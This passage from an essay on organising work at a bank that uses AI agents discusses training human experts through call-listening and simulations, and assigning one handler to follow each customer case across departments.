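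Audits need experts, so the bank has to keep training some. It could have beginners listen to the sampled calls alongside experienced handlers. Listening teaches them less than taking calls would, but the bank needs somebody to do it anyway. Catalini and colleagues similarly recommend replacing lost routine work with practice on realistic simulations. Their model assumes that this works. In its simpler version, an hour of simulation teaches as much as an hour of real work.

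### One person for the whole case

The bank could also make one person responsible for each customer's problem from the first call until it is solved, with AI agents doing some of the steps. If the widow's paperwork goes wrong in March, the handler who took her call in January hears about it. Unmeasured work is then easier to trace to the handler, which should discourage neglect. The handler can also learn from results that arrive long after the call.

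Following a whole case is most useful when problems cross departments. The help desk may have closed the widow's call successfully and the payments team may have met its deadline, while her mortgage payment failed because neither knew what the other had done. Both teams score well, but someone who follows the whole case can see that she is in trouble.

The responsible person needs time and authority as well as a title. The Dutch benefit officials lacked authority, but the more likely problem at the bank is lack of time. If AI agents let the bank assign 1,000 cases a week to one handler, she would have less than two and a half minutes for each. That may be enough time to approve the agent's work, but not to call the widow back.
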